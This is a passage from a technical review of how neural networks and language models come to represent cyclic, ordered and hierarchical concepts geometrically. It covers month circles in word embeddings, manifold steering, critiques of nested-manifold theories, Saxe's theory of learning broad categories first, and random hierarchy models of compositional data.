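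Modell and colleagues measured how far each year lay from 1900 along the curve in GPT-2 and found that the order was almost perfectly chronological, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In three dimensions, the weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral 7B also weave up and down, which was not visible in the original two-dimensional plots.

The theory describes how meaning and geometry correspond, but it assumes the correspondence instead of deriving it from training. Testing it also requires deciding in advance how far apart two meanings are, which is easier for dates than for most concepts.

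### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose a cause. They begin with word embeddings such as word2vec, which assign each word a vector on the basis of how often words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur together. The table that determines the vectors is approximately

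Mᵢⱼ = log( Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) ),

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Training finds the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that M multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of every word's embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

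In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. Suppose it depends on nothing else, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(j − i), with C(s) = C(−s) and separations that wrap around the year. To see what M does to a wave, let vⱼ = cos(ωj), where ω = 2πk/12 and k is a whole number, so that the wave fits the year exactly. Writing j = i + s gives

(Mv)ᵢ = Σₛ C(s) cos(ω(i + s)) = cos(ωi) · Σₛ C(s) cos(ωs) − sin(ωi) · Σₛ C(s) sin(ωs).

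The last sum is zero because the terms for s and −s cancel. M therefore multiplies the cosine wave by Σₛ C(s) cos(ωs), so the wave is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The same steps show that the sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. With k = 1, the cosine and sine together place the twelve months evenly around a circle.

Four seasons make the result easy to check by hand. Let the entries of M be 4 for a season with itself, 2 for adjacent seasons and 1 for opposite ones. M maps (1, 0, −1, 0) to (3, 0, −3, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) to (0, 3, 0, −3), so both are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 3. Together they place the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), up to a common scale. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 1 and moves the seasons alternately up and down. After scaling, the circle has a radius of 1.22 and the seasons sit 0.5 above or below its plane,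 so the loop ripples like the ones that Modell and colleagues plotted.

The mathematics also covers concepts that don't wrap around, such as years. If the association between two years falls off exponentially with the time between them, the coordinates are still waves, but the curve is open and the frequencies are not whole numbers. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first few principal components show a simple arc and later ones show ripples. For places on a map, the waves extend in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns for months, years and American states in both word embeddings and the internal activity of large language models.

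They then deleted every month-to-month entry from a table of 25,000 words, which removed the statistics that the derivation uses. The months, excluding May because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the correct order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the months' relations to such words are enough to recover the months' order. The eigenvalues that reflect the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. The reconstruction failed with non-seasonal words, such as the numbers from "one" to "seventeen".

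### Symmetry without tracking

These results support a link between the symmetry of data and the symmetry of representations, even without tracking. Word embeddings have no state that changes over time and no readout that follows an input, but moving every month forward by one still corresponds to rotating the circle by 30 degrees. Step 2 of the tracking argument predicts this kind of equivariance.

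The symmetry follows here because the training objective constrains the relation between every pair of words. If moving all the months forward by one leaves the table of targets unchanged, it also leaves the inner products between the embeddings unchanged, so a rotation can map each month's vector to the next. Tracking constrains only the readout, so it cannot transfer the symmetry in the same way.

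The symmetry is also weaker than the one in Ruffini and colleagues' generative models, where rotating a jointed leg turns one valid image into another. Moving the months forward by one turns "Christmas is in December" into a false sentence, and only the average frequencies stay roughly the same.

The theory matches observations of large language models but has not been proved for them, because they are trained to predict the next token and their representations depend on context. For example, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a more regular circle in later layers. The theory also does not directly cover the character count, which is not a word and which the model has to compute from the lengths of many tokens. Karkada and colleagues note that the theory does not explain the geometry of hierarchical concepts either.

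### Comparing candidate shapes

A plot that looks like a circle is weak evidence, since a researcher can usually choose among many projections. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare shapes numerically. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart two labels should be. With dates scaled from 0 to 1, a line puts 1 January and 31 December a distance of 1 apart, while a circle puts them together and makes dates six months apart the most distant. For each shape, the method finds the linear map W that makes distances between the projected activity vectors x match the specified distances d as closely as possible. It then measures the remaining error, or stress, on examples that it did not use to find W:

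S = Σ ( ‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

The researchers applied the method to short questions about three people, such as who was born first or who waters the plants most often. The candidate shapes included lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. The best shape depended on the concept and was usually the same across models from three families. It could also change when the researchers asked a different question about the same facts. Adding noise to the directions the method identified made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random directions had almost no effect.

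The method can choose only among the shapes it is given. Tiblias and colleagues report that the shapes' stress scores are often so close that separating them required further statistical tests. A good fit shows only that a linear map can extract the shape. If a model stored the seven weekdays along seven perpendicular axes, a linear map could arrange them in a circle or any other pattern, and the same map would work just as well on new questions about those days. The test is more informative when it uses values that were absent from the fit, such as new dates.

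### Steering along the curve

If a model uses the shape of a curved representation, moving its activity along the curve should change the output more naturally than moving it straight across. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activity in layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. The weekday outputs also had a cyclic order, because when the model favours Friday, it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

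Distances along the two curves agreed closely, while straight-line distances through the activity agreed less well with distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Correlation using distance along the activity curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then replaced the model's activity with a series of 50 points between two answers. Points along the curve moved the output smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

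One possible reason for the jumps is distance from the centre of the circle. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its angle is still midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a model that used only the angle would pass through the days in order. The jumps suggest that the output also depends on the distance from the centre or on the ripples outside the plane.

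Part of the curve's advantage comes from the method, because a curve drawn through the average activity for Tuesday and Wednesday must pass through states that produce those answers. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more demanding test in the opposite direction. They searched for changes to the activity that would move the output along its natural curve, without requiring the activity itself to follow a curve, and found paths that bent in the same way as the activity curve. They report similar results in a video model that simulates a car on a hill.

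The comparison measures how natural the intermediate outputs are. Both routes finish at the same point, so someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday gains nothing by following the curve. Doing so also requires labelled examples for every value along the way, which are easy to collect for weekdays but not for a concept whose values nobody has listed.

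## How composed transformations could give nested manifolds

Each circle or curve found in language models represents a single quantity, such as the day of the week. In a whole scene, many quantities vary together. According to step 4 of the tracking argument, scenes come from layers of transformations, so the activity of a network tracking them lies on manifolds nested inside one another. Ruffini and colleagues published one version of this step in January 2025, and Ruffini published another in October.

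### Adding constraints

In the January version, Ruffini and colleagues begin with the network's full state space, M₀, and cut it down in stages. At stage i, a coarse-graining operator Gᵢ summarises the state x in fewer numbers, and a constraint Cᵢ requires the summary to satisfy an equation. The states that remain are

Mᵢ = { x in Mᵢ₋₁ : Cᵢ(Gᵢ(x)) = 0 }.

A toy network could have six state variables: one for the kind of animal, two for the colours of its coat and eyes, and three for its pose. G₁ keeps only the first variable, and C₁ requires it to have the value for "cat". This leaves M₁ with five dimensions. G₂ keeps the two colours, and C₂ requires a white coat and blue eyes. This leaves M₂ with three dimensions, and its points are the poses of a white cat with blue eyes.

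The sets are nested because the definition makes each one part of the one before. Any list of constraints, in any order, would give nested sets. If the colours came first, M₁ would contain all white animals with blue eyes, including some dogs, and M₂ would be the same as before. Ruffini and colleagues try to fix the order by requiring every state that satisfies a later constraint to satisfy the earlier ones too. But some dogs are white with blue eyes, so that constraint fails the requirement unless it already includes being a cat. The hierarchy is then an assumption. They acknowledge that real constraints probably also form parallel threads.

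They also say that the constraints correspond to the symmetries of a hierarchical Lie group, but they don't derive this. The correspondence is doubtful for the first constraint in their example, because if cats and cars lie on separate manifolds, being a cat is not the setting of any generator.

### Leaving out transformations

The October version starts from the transformations that generate the scene. Ruffini arranges them in a chain of ever smaller families,

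G = H₀ ⊃ H₁ ⊃ … ⊃ H_L,

where each family omits some of the generators in the one before. Suppose a scene has three controls, one each for the camera, the cat's body and its face. H₀ can change all three, H₁ only the body and face, H₂ only the face, and H₃ nothing. Ruffini defines the reduced manifold at each level as a quotient, Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁/Hₖ.

Taking a quotient by a family of transformations means treating two things as the same point if a transformation in the family can turn one into the other. If the family is all rotations of an object, all the object's orientations become one point. For a plane that rotates about its centre, each circle around the centre becomes a point, and the only remaining coordinate is the circle's radius.

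Ruffini writes that each quotient lies inside the previous one and has fewer dimensions, but a quotient is not automatically a subset. If we quotient the plane by rotations about a centre, each point of the new space is a whole circle, not a point of the plane. We can often choose one point to represent each circle, such as the point where it crosses a line drawn outwards from the centre. But for some quotients, a consistent choice is impossible. A plain bar looks the same after half a turn, so its two directions count as one orientation. If we mark one end and turn the bar through 180 degrees, the orientation returns to where it started, but the mark is at the other end.

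The dimensions also do not fall as Ruffini describes. The three controls give M₀ three dimensions. Dividing by H₁ discards the body and face settings, so M₁ has one dimension, the camera. H₂ changes only the face, whose setting is already gone, so dividing by H₂ leaves M₂ the same as M₁. In general, H₂ is part of H₁, so dividing by H₁ removes everything H₂ could remove.

There are two ways to repair the construction. The first replaces quotients with orbits, the sets of states that a family can reach from a given starting state. H₀ reaches all three dimensions, H₁ reaches two with the camera fixed, and H₂ reaches one with the camera and body fixed. These sets are nested, and they match the January version, in which each constraint fixes another control. The second keeps the quotients but starts with the smallest family, which gives increasingly coarse summaries. Discarding the face leaves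 the camera and body, and then discarding the body leaves only the camera.

In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) independently developed a theory of such summaries. He considers a random process whose transition probabilities stay the same when a group transforms both the present state and the next one. He proves that if we record only which orbit the process is in, we can predict the record's future as well from the record as from the complete state. Larger groups give coarser records. But the theorem requires the dynamics to have this symmetry, which tracking does not guarantee.

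### When the families don't close

Ruffini builds each family Hₖ by multiplying transformations from the remaining levels. For the result to be a group, applying any two members in succession must give another member. The two-jointed leg, whose elbow starts 12 cm from the shoulder at (12, 0), breaks this rule. If we turn the elbow by 90 degrees and then the shoulder by −90, the lower segment ends up pointing in its original direction, but 12 cm further left and 12 cm lower. Repeating this movement would put the elbow at (−12, −24), almost 27 cm from the shoulder, which no setting of the two joints can do.

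The smallest group that contains both rotations also contains every slide in the plane, which would detach the leg from the body. A pseudogroup allows transformations with limited domains, but this doesn't help because smaller rotations cause the same problem.

Describing the leg by its joint angles avoids this. Within the joints' limits, adding 20 degrees to one angle and 30 to the other is always another transformation of the same kind. But the additions commute, so neither joint comes first. For this leg, switching to joint angles therefore makes the transformations closed under composition but loses their order.

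Ruffini appeals to the Spencer sequence, a mathematical tool for checking whether local symmetry rules are consistent with one another. Such a check could rule out an inconsistent chain but could not choose between two consistent ones. He does not apply the check to an example, and he lists formal links to the Spencer sequence as future work.

### One frame of an animated cat

Ruffini illustrates the chain with the controls for his digital cat, which resembles the one in the animated film *Flow*. The last column of the table below shows which part of the picture each set of controls affects.

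| Level | Controls | What changes in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera position, direction and lens | Everything |
| 2 | Position and direction of the body | The whole cat |
| 3 | Spine | The trunk and the parts attached to it |
| 4 | Limbs, paws and tail | The limb or tail that moves |
| 5 | Face | The face |
| 6 | Fur | The coat |
| 7 | Lighting | Brightness throughout the scene |
| 8 | Surroundings, exposure and camera jitter | Potentially everything |

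To draw a frame, the program applies the levels from the top of the table down. A network that receives the finished frame has to work out the settings, and Ruffini proposes a version of predictive coding for this, in which predictions pass down the levels and errors pass up. The most detailed level goes first, and each level performs four operations:

1. *Predict.* Apply the current estimate of the transformation, γ̂ₖ, to the reference picture I₀.
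2. *Compare.* Subtract the predicted picture from the actual picture I.
3. *Correct.* Find the small transformation that best accounts for the difference, and update the estimate with the part that this level can express.
4. *Pass on the remainder.* Undo the estimated transformation, which leaves the difference γ̂ₖ⁻¹·I − I₀, then coarse-grain that difference and send it to the next level.

Suppose the cat's body has moved 4 pixels to the right since the last frame, and a foreleg has swung forward, moving its paw another 3. The nose is then 4 pixels from its predicted position and the paw is 7. If the limb level updates first, using only its own controls, it attributes all 7 pixels to the leg. The body level then receives an error of 4 at the nose and none at the paw, and the best compromise is a shift of 2. Each further round halves the mistake in both estimates, which approach 4 for the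 body and 3 for the leg. Starting with the body level leads to the same answer, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either order.

Coarse-graining can make this quicker. If the limb level passes on a summary that ignores the paws, such as the position of the nose, the body level finds the shift of 4 immediately. The limb level can then correct its estimate from 7 to 3. Ruffini therefore requires the summary to be unaffected by the transformations in Hₖ and to change with those in Hₖ₊₁.

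Those two requirements conflict, because Hₖ₊₁ is part of Hₖ. A summary that is unaffected by everything in Hₖ is also unaffected by everything in Hₖ₊₁, so it contains no information about the settings the next level controls. The correction step has the same problem, because whatever level k cannot express lies outside Hₖ and therefore outside all the smaller families above it. In the nose-and-paw example the scheme works because each level has its own controls. Ruffini's appendix on the cat comes close to this arrangement, since it fits each level's error using only that level's generators. The main text fits the error with the generators of every level at once. That would give 4 and 3 immediately, but each level would need access to the controls of all the others.

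Ruffini interprets a remainder that persists at the last level as a sign that the model lacks a generator or doesn't fit the scene. In the chain he defines, a remainder could also persist because the level that received it couldn't correct it.

The idea that a coarse level can work from coarse messages alone has better support. Rosas considers 40 gas molecules that move at random between two chambers, with an observer who detects each molecule's position unreliably. A complete belief state assigns a probability to each of about a trillion arrangements. Beliefs about how many molecules are in one chamber need only 41 probabilities, and the observer can update them from just the number detected there. These beliefs are correct given those counts, though they can be less accurate than beliefs based on every detection.

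### Two circles with no order

The same manifold may have more than one consistent chain of nested manifolds. Suppose an object's orientation and hue each go through a full cycle independently, so that its state is a point on a torus, as with the turntable and lamp. Leaving out the hue changes first gives a circle of orientations at a fixed hue, while leaving out the rotations first gives a circle of hues at a fixed orientation. A network can track the object perfectly without representing either circle as higher in a hierarchy than the other.

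Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, use a similar example, an object that changes hue and moves around a grid whose opposite edges join. They propose a representation with separate circles for hue, horizontal position and vertical position. They call a representation disentangled if it divides into parts that are each changed by only one group of transformations.

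They also point out that you often can't tell from an abstract group which division is useful. On the torus of hues and orientations, for example, the transformations that advance both angles by the same amount also form a group. Their orbits are diagonal circles, which would provide another chain.

Transformations that do not commute, such as rotations in three dimensions, involve a similar choice. A chain could go from all rotations to those about a single axis, but any axis would work equally well.

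Rosas's theory allows for this because it organises summaries by all the subgroups of a symmetry group, which generally form a branching structure. He tested it on a 400-neuron Hopfield network, a recurrent network that settles into stored patterns. The network stored the letters G, J and R in eight versions each, with four rotations of the letter and four of its mirror image. One summary keeps the letter and whether it is mirrored, and another keeps the letter and whether it is on its side. Both contain more detail than the letter alone, but neither contains the other. Summaries based on the symmetries predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random summaries of the same size. The network got its symmetry from storing every version of each letter, so the test does not show that tracking structured data would produce such symmetry.

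In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) trained networks to predict pictures after a series of known moves. In one environment, a ball moved on a ten-by-ten grid whose opposite edges were joined. The design required each move to rotate the network's representation, but did not specify the direction of rotation. The network recovered a torus, even when each position was input as an arbitrary code, so that neighbouring positions looked no more alike than distant ones.

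The network separated the two directions of movement only after Quessard and colleagues added a penalty for using more rotations than necessary. With prediction alone, each move rotated a mixture of all four dimensions of the representation. With the penalty, vertical moves rotated one plane by 36 degrees, and horizontal moves rotated a perpendicular plane by the same amount. With pictures of a teapot, the method put rotation and background colour in separate parts of the representation. These networks represented the factors side by side and still predicted a world of composed transformations, so composition doesn't force a hierarchy. The design built in equivariance, so the experiments don't show that networks learn it without help.

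### Data that would favour one order

Some scenes do contain an order. The cat's limbs have one because their reference frames are nested, so turning the shoulder moves the entire leg, while turning the elbow moves only the lower segment.

This asymmetry can be measured by averaging over one joint angle at a time. The claw's position is the elbow's position plus the contribution of the lower segment. If both joints could turn all the way round, averaging the claw's position over every elbow angle would cancel the lower segment's contribution and leave the elbow's position, from which the shoulder angle can still be recovered. Averaging over every shoulder angle would give the shoulder's position, which contains no information about the elbow angle. When hue and orientation lie on separate circles, averaging over either one preserves the information about the other.

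Reference frames do not put all eight levels of the digital cat in order, though. The face and the forelegs both move with the trunk, but neither moves with the other, so they are separate branches of a tree. Fur and lighting have no natural order either, because a pixel's brightness is roughly the reflectance of the surface multiplied by the strength of the light. Fur that reflects 40% of a light of strength 100 looks the same as fur that reflects 80% of a light of strength 50.

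A difference in scale can also create an order. If the two circles of a torus have radii of 100 and 1, the torus looks like a single large circle from a distance, and the angle around the small circle becomes visible only close up. If the radii are equal, neither angle is coarser. The radii depend on how strongly each parameter affects the measurements, so a change of camera could reverse the order without changing the group. Differences in speed could also create an order, for instance if the camera drifts slowly while the cat's ears twitch.

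Conditional features have a more definite order. For example, how far the claws extend can vary in pictures of cats but doesn't apply to pictures of cars. One can know that an object is a cat without knowing the position of its claws, but that position has no meaning unless the object has claws. This order fits the January example of recognising a cat before its details, but it comes from a branching set of categories, which a single family of smooth transformations does not provide.

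An order in the data still need not appear in the network. If a network tracking the leg stored the two joint angles on separate circles, averaging its activity over either angle would preserve the other. Both this arrangement and a nested one would satisfy the tracking condition, provided that the readout matched the picture. Networks can recover such variables, as Recanatesi and colleagues' arm network did when it came to encode joint angles while learning to predict positions.

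Neither version of the argument includes an experiment. Ruffini and colleagues state that they did not create or analyse any new data. Ruffini leaves tests to future work, and no published test appears to have followed.

An experimenter could test this with two films of the digital cat that have the same number of controls and the same amount of movement. In the first, the tail is attached to the body and turns with it. In the second, it floats alongside and moves independently. After training a network to track each film, the experimenter would average its activity over all tail positions and, separately, over all body positions. If tracking composed transformations produces nesting, the first average should preserve the body's position much better than the second preserves the tail's, but only when the tail is attached. The difference should also be larger than in an untrained copy of the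 network, which could inherit some asymmetry from the pictures.

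## How training on hierarchical data produces hierarchy

Ruffini's chain of transformation families is still untested, but researchers have run controlled experiments on two other theories, which trace hierarchy to the way networks learn. One concerns categories, such as animals that divide into birds and fish, and the other concerns parts and wholes, such as a face with eyes, a nose and a mouth.

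### Learning broad categories before narrow ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns which items have which properties. Its input x identifies an item, its hidden layer computes h = W₁x, and its output W₂h predicts the item's properties. Both layers are linear, so the single matrix W₂W₁ could replace them without changing the output, but the hidden layer changes the order in which the network learns.

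One of their simulations used four items and seven properties, in this pattern:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition breaks the table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are associated. We can find the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, two animals or two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share one. The four-by-four matrix of these counts multiplies (1, 1, −1, −1), the pattern that separates animals from plants, by 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. It multiplies (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates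 the canary from the salmon, by 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, about 1.73 and 1, so the broader distinction is stronger.

In the network, a mode's strength is a = cd, where the weight c carries the mode into the hidden layer and d carries it out. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

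The constant τ sets the unit of time. If c and d start out small and equal, it follows that

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is close to zero, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so strong modes take off sooner than weak ones. From a starting strength a₀, the full solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ ).

To get from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value, a mode takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). Without a hidden layer, the strength b follows τ db/dt = s − b and takes about τ·ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. With ε = 0.0001, the times are:

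| Mode | Singular value | With a hidden layer | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.8τ | 10.2τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 5.6τ | 9.8τ |
| Canary against salmon, or oak against rose | 1.00 | 9.2τ | 9.2τ |

Each mode contributes one coordinate to an item's hidden representation, in proportion to √a. At time 3.5τ, the network has learned 91% of the distinction between animals and plants but only 10% of the one between the canary and the salmon. The canary's representation is then 0.44 from the salmon's and 1.30 from the oak's. By the end of training, these distances are 1.41 and 1.65. The hierarchy is therefore much more pronounced midway through training than at the end.

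The network also makes temporary mistakes. At 3.5τ, its prediction that a salmon can fly reaches about 0.43, because it has learned to group the salmon with the other animals, one of which flies. The prediction returns to zero once the network distinguishes the salmon from the animal that flies. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never shows this rise and fall.

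The result also holds for larger trees, in which each property passes from the root to the leaves with a small chance of flipping at every branch. Broader distinctions again have larger singular values. If every node has the same number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with the level.

A nonlinear network in an earlier simulation also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear theory produces a similar plot, although the comparison is by eye. Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with long stable periods and sudden changes, but this comparison is qualitative too.

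Children's naming is a partial exception, since people learn names like "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". The theory can accommodate this because the tree of categories does not determine the order of learning by itself. If the categories at the middle level have opposing properties, so that members of different categories are negatively correlated, that level can have the largest singular value and be learned first.

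### What determines the geometry

The geometry of the hidden layer depends on the initial weights as well as on the task. The task alone allows many geometries, because the first layer can apply any invertible matrix if the second applies its inverse, as with the linear autoencoder in the tracking argument. But Saxe and colleagues show that training from small random weights leaves little freedom except rotation, which preserves every distance. Two networks trained this way can have very different individual units and still represent the same items as similar. Networks that start with large weights can learn the same facts but with different similarities between items.

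The network acquires a hierarchy when the correlations in its data are hierarchical, and the learning rule itself does not favour trees. If the items form a ring in which neighbours share properties, the modes are waves around the ring, much like those that place the months on a circle in word embeddings. A property such as sex, which varies within species, adds a mode that separates males from females across the whole tree of species.

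The correlations must also stand out from chance. Suppose a category contains Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f properties. Its properties occur with probability p in its members, and everything else in the table occurs with probability q. A linear network can learn the category only if

[ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

is greater than 1. Let p be 0.6 and q be 0.2, which makes the factor in brackets 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

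This theory is limited because it assumes slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. The network also receives each item's identity directly, so it never has to recognise a canary from an image.

### Parts, wholes and synonyms

The theory of parts and wholes starts from raw input. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduce the random hierarchy model, an artificial classification task. A class label generates a group of high-level features, each of these generates a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Five numbers describe a task:

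- n_c, the number of classes;
- L, the number of levels of rules;
- s, the number of features in the group that replaces each feature;
- m, the number of alternative groups, or synonyms, that can replace the same feature;
- v, the number of different features available at each level.

The rules are random, with the restriction that no group can have two different parents. The input therefore always determines the class.

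When n_c = 10, L = 3, s = 2, m = 8 and v = 10, each class label is replaced by one of eight pairs of features. Each feature in that pair is replaced by one of its own eight pairs, giving four features, and repeating the step gives an input of eight features. This makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with eight options each, so each class has 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible inputs, and all ten classes together have about 2 × 10⁷.

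A network can identify synonyms, which are pairs with the same parent, by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. Suppose AB and CD are synonyms. The class affects the first pair of the input only through that pair's parent, which generates each of its synonyms equally often. So if 14% of the inputs that begin with AB belong to class 1, 14% of those that begin with CD do too. For a pair with a different parent, the figure might be 7%. A network that gives the same representation to pairs with the same class frequencies has recovered their parents.

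The number of examples this takes depends on the size of those differences and on the sampling noise. Within one class, a sequence of L choices determines the first pair, so m^L sequences are spread over mv allowed pairs. Each pair receives m^L/(mv) sequences on average, which is 512/80 = 6.4 in the example. Because the rules are random, the actual counts vary around this average, and this variation is the signal. For a random count with mean n, the typical relative variation is 1/√n, or about 40% here.

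With P training examples, each combination of class and first pair appears P/(n_c·m·v) times on average. The relative sampling error is one over the square root of that number. The error falls to the size of the signal when

P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(mv), which gives P = n_c·m^L.

In the example this is 10 × 8³ = 5,120, or one in 4,096 possible inputs. The argument assumes the choices are independent, but a longer calculation gives the same result when m and n_c are large.

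Once the network has identified the synonyms, it can replace each pair with its parent and reduce eight features to four. The parents are more strongly correlated with the class than their pairs were, so the higher levels are easier. Repeating the procedure leaves two features and then the class. The number of distinct patterns falls from about 21 million to 5,120, then to 80 and finally to 10. (It is a coincidence of these settings that the first reduction gives the same number as the sample estimate.)

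### What it takes to learn the hierarchy

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the task. The number of training examples needed to reduce the error to a tenth of the chance level closely followed n_c·m^L. Deep fully connected networks, whose connections do not match the tree, needed about 2^L times as many. Both numbers grow as a power of the input length. Adding a level to the example task doubles the input to 16 features and raises the estimate for a convolutional network to about 41,000 training examples, while the number of possible inputs rises to 3.5 × 10¹⁴.

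Networks with a single hidden layer did much worse, needing a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Poggio and colleagues had earlier argued that depth helps partly because deep networks can represent compositional functions with far fewer parameters. Theorists call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. In the example, the class is a function of eight features with ten possible values each, so a complete table would have 10⁸ entries. Seven small tables, each mapping a pair to its parent, need only 700 entries in total.

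But a function with a short description is not always easy to learn. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues showed this by choosing rules that make every group of features equally common in every class. The function keeps the same tree and small tables, but a single group no longer gives any evidence about the class. Deep networks with a matching architecture stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs, particularly when v was greater than 2. Although depth allows a compact solution, training relies on correlations between feature groups and the label to find it.

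Deep networks also failed in the "lazy" regime, in which the network is so wide that its hidden representations barely change during training. They could use some of the correlations between input and label, but their error remained substantial even with nearly all the data. To learn the task from few examples, a network has to build new representations.

To test those representations, the researchers replaced every group at one level with a synonym and measured the average squared change in a layer's activity. They then divided that change by the average squared difference in the layer's activity between two unrelated inputs. A score near 1 means that the swap changes the layer's activity about as much as replacing the whole input does, and a score near 0 means that the activity barely changes.

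In a network trained on data with eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels, the second layer stopped responding to synonym swaps at the lowest level, the third layer stopped responding to swaps one level up, and so on. All these invariances appeared at about the same number of training examples, and the test error fell at the same point. An experimenter can therefore measure the hierarchy in this network one layer and one level at a time.

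The swaps also show that the deeper layers have largely discarded information about which synonym the input used. This helps explain why the intrinsic dimension of these networks' activity falls from layer to layer. The fall alone could mean that some variables had only shrunk relative to others.

The theory's link to gradient descent was initially incomplete, because Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues analysed only the first training step of a simplified network that sees one group of features. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the mathematics to deep convolutional networks. It shows that, from inputs and labels alone, each layer can learn an adequate substitute for the rules at its level.

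For real images, the evidence is much weaker. If we assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 34,000 examples for CIFAR-10, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in photographs, and a range this wide is easy to match.

### Predicting the next symbol

Ordinary text has no class labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. The last symbol serves as the label. Its correlation with another symbol falls by a factor of m for each level higher their nearest common ancestor is in the tree.

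Sampling noise falls only as 1/√P, so each additional level requires m² times as many examples. Correlations through an ancestor at level ℓ become detectable at about

P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the thresholds for the three levels are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. As the number of training examples passes each threshold, a network can use the previous symbol, then the previous three, then the previous seven. Memorising whole sequences of eight symbols would require at least 67 million examples, one for each possible sequence. Transformers trained on this data improved in steps, at roughly the predicted thresholds.

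To find out what a convolutional network represented, Cagnetta and Wyart changed its input in two ways. One change replaced a hidden symbol in the tree and everything it had generated. The other kept the hidden symbol but used a different rule to generate the symbols below it. As the training set grew, deeper layers stopped responding to changes of rule but still responded to changes of hidden symbol. This happened first for symbols near the bottom of the tree and later for those higher up, again at about the predicted training set sizes.

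In the classification task, by contrast, every level appeared at the same time. The label is at the top of the tree, so the lowest groups have the weakest correlations with it, and a network that can detect those correlations can also detect the stronger ones. A network that predicts symbols can learn the low-level groups long before the others, because a neighbouring symbol gives strong evidence about them.

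*Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports a similar order during training. Language models trained on artificial grammars learned the levels closest to the visible symbols fastest and kept improving on them while learning the deeper levels.

Cagnetta and Wyart also tested part of the theory on real text, using lines from Shakespeare and English Wikipedia articles split into characters. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters falls roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. By the same comparison with sampling noise, the useful context should grow with training-set size P as P^(1/2.8), so doubling it would take about seven times as much data. When they trained transformers with different context lengths, each stopped improving at the training-set size this relation predicts. The Wikipedia articles behaved similarly.

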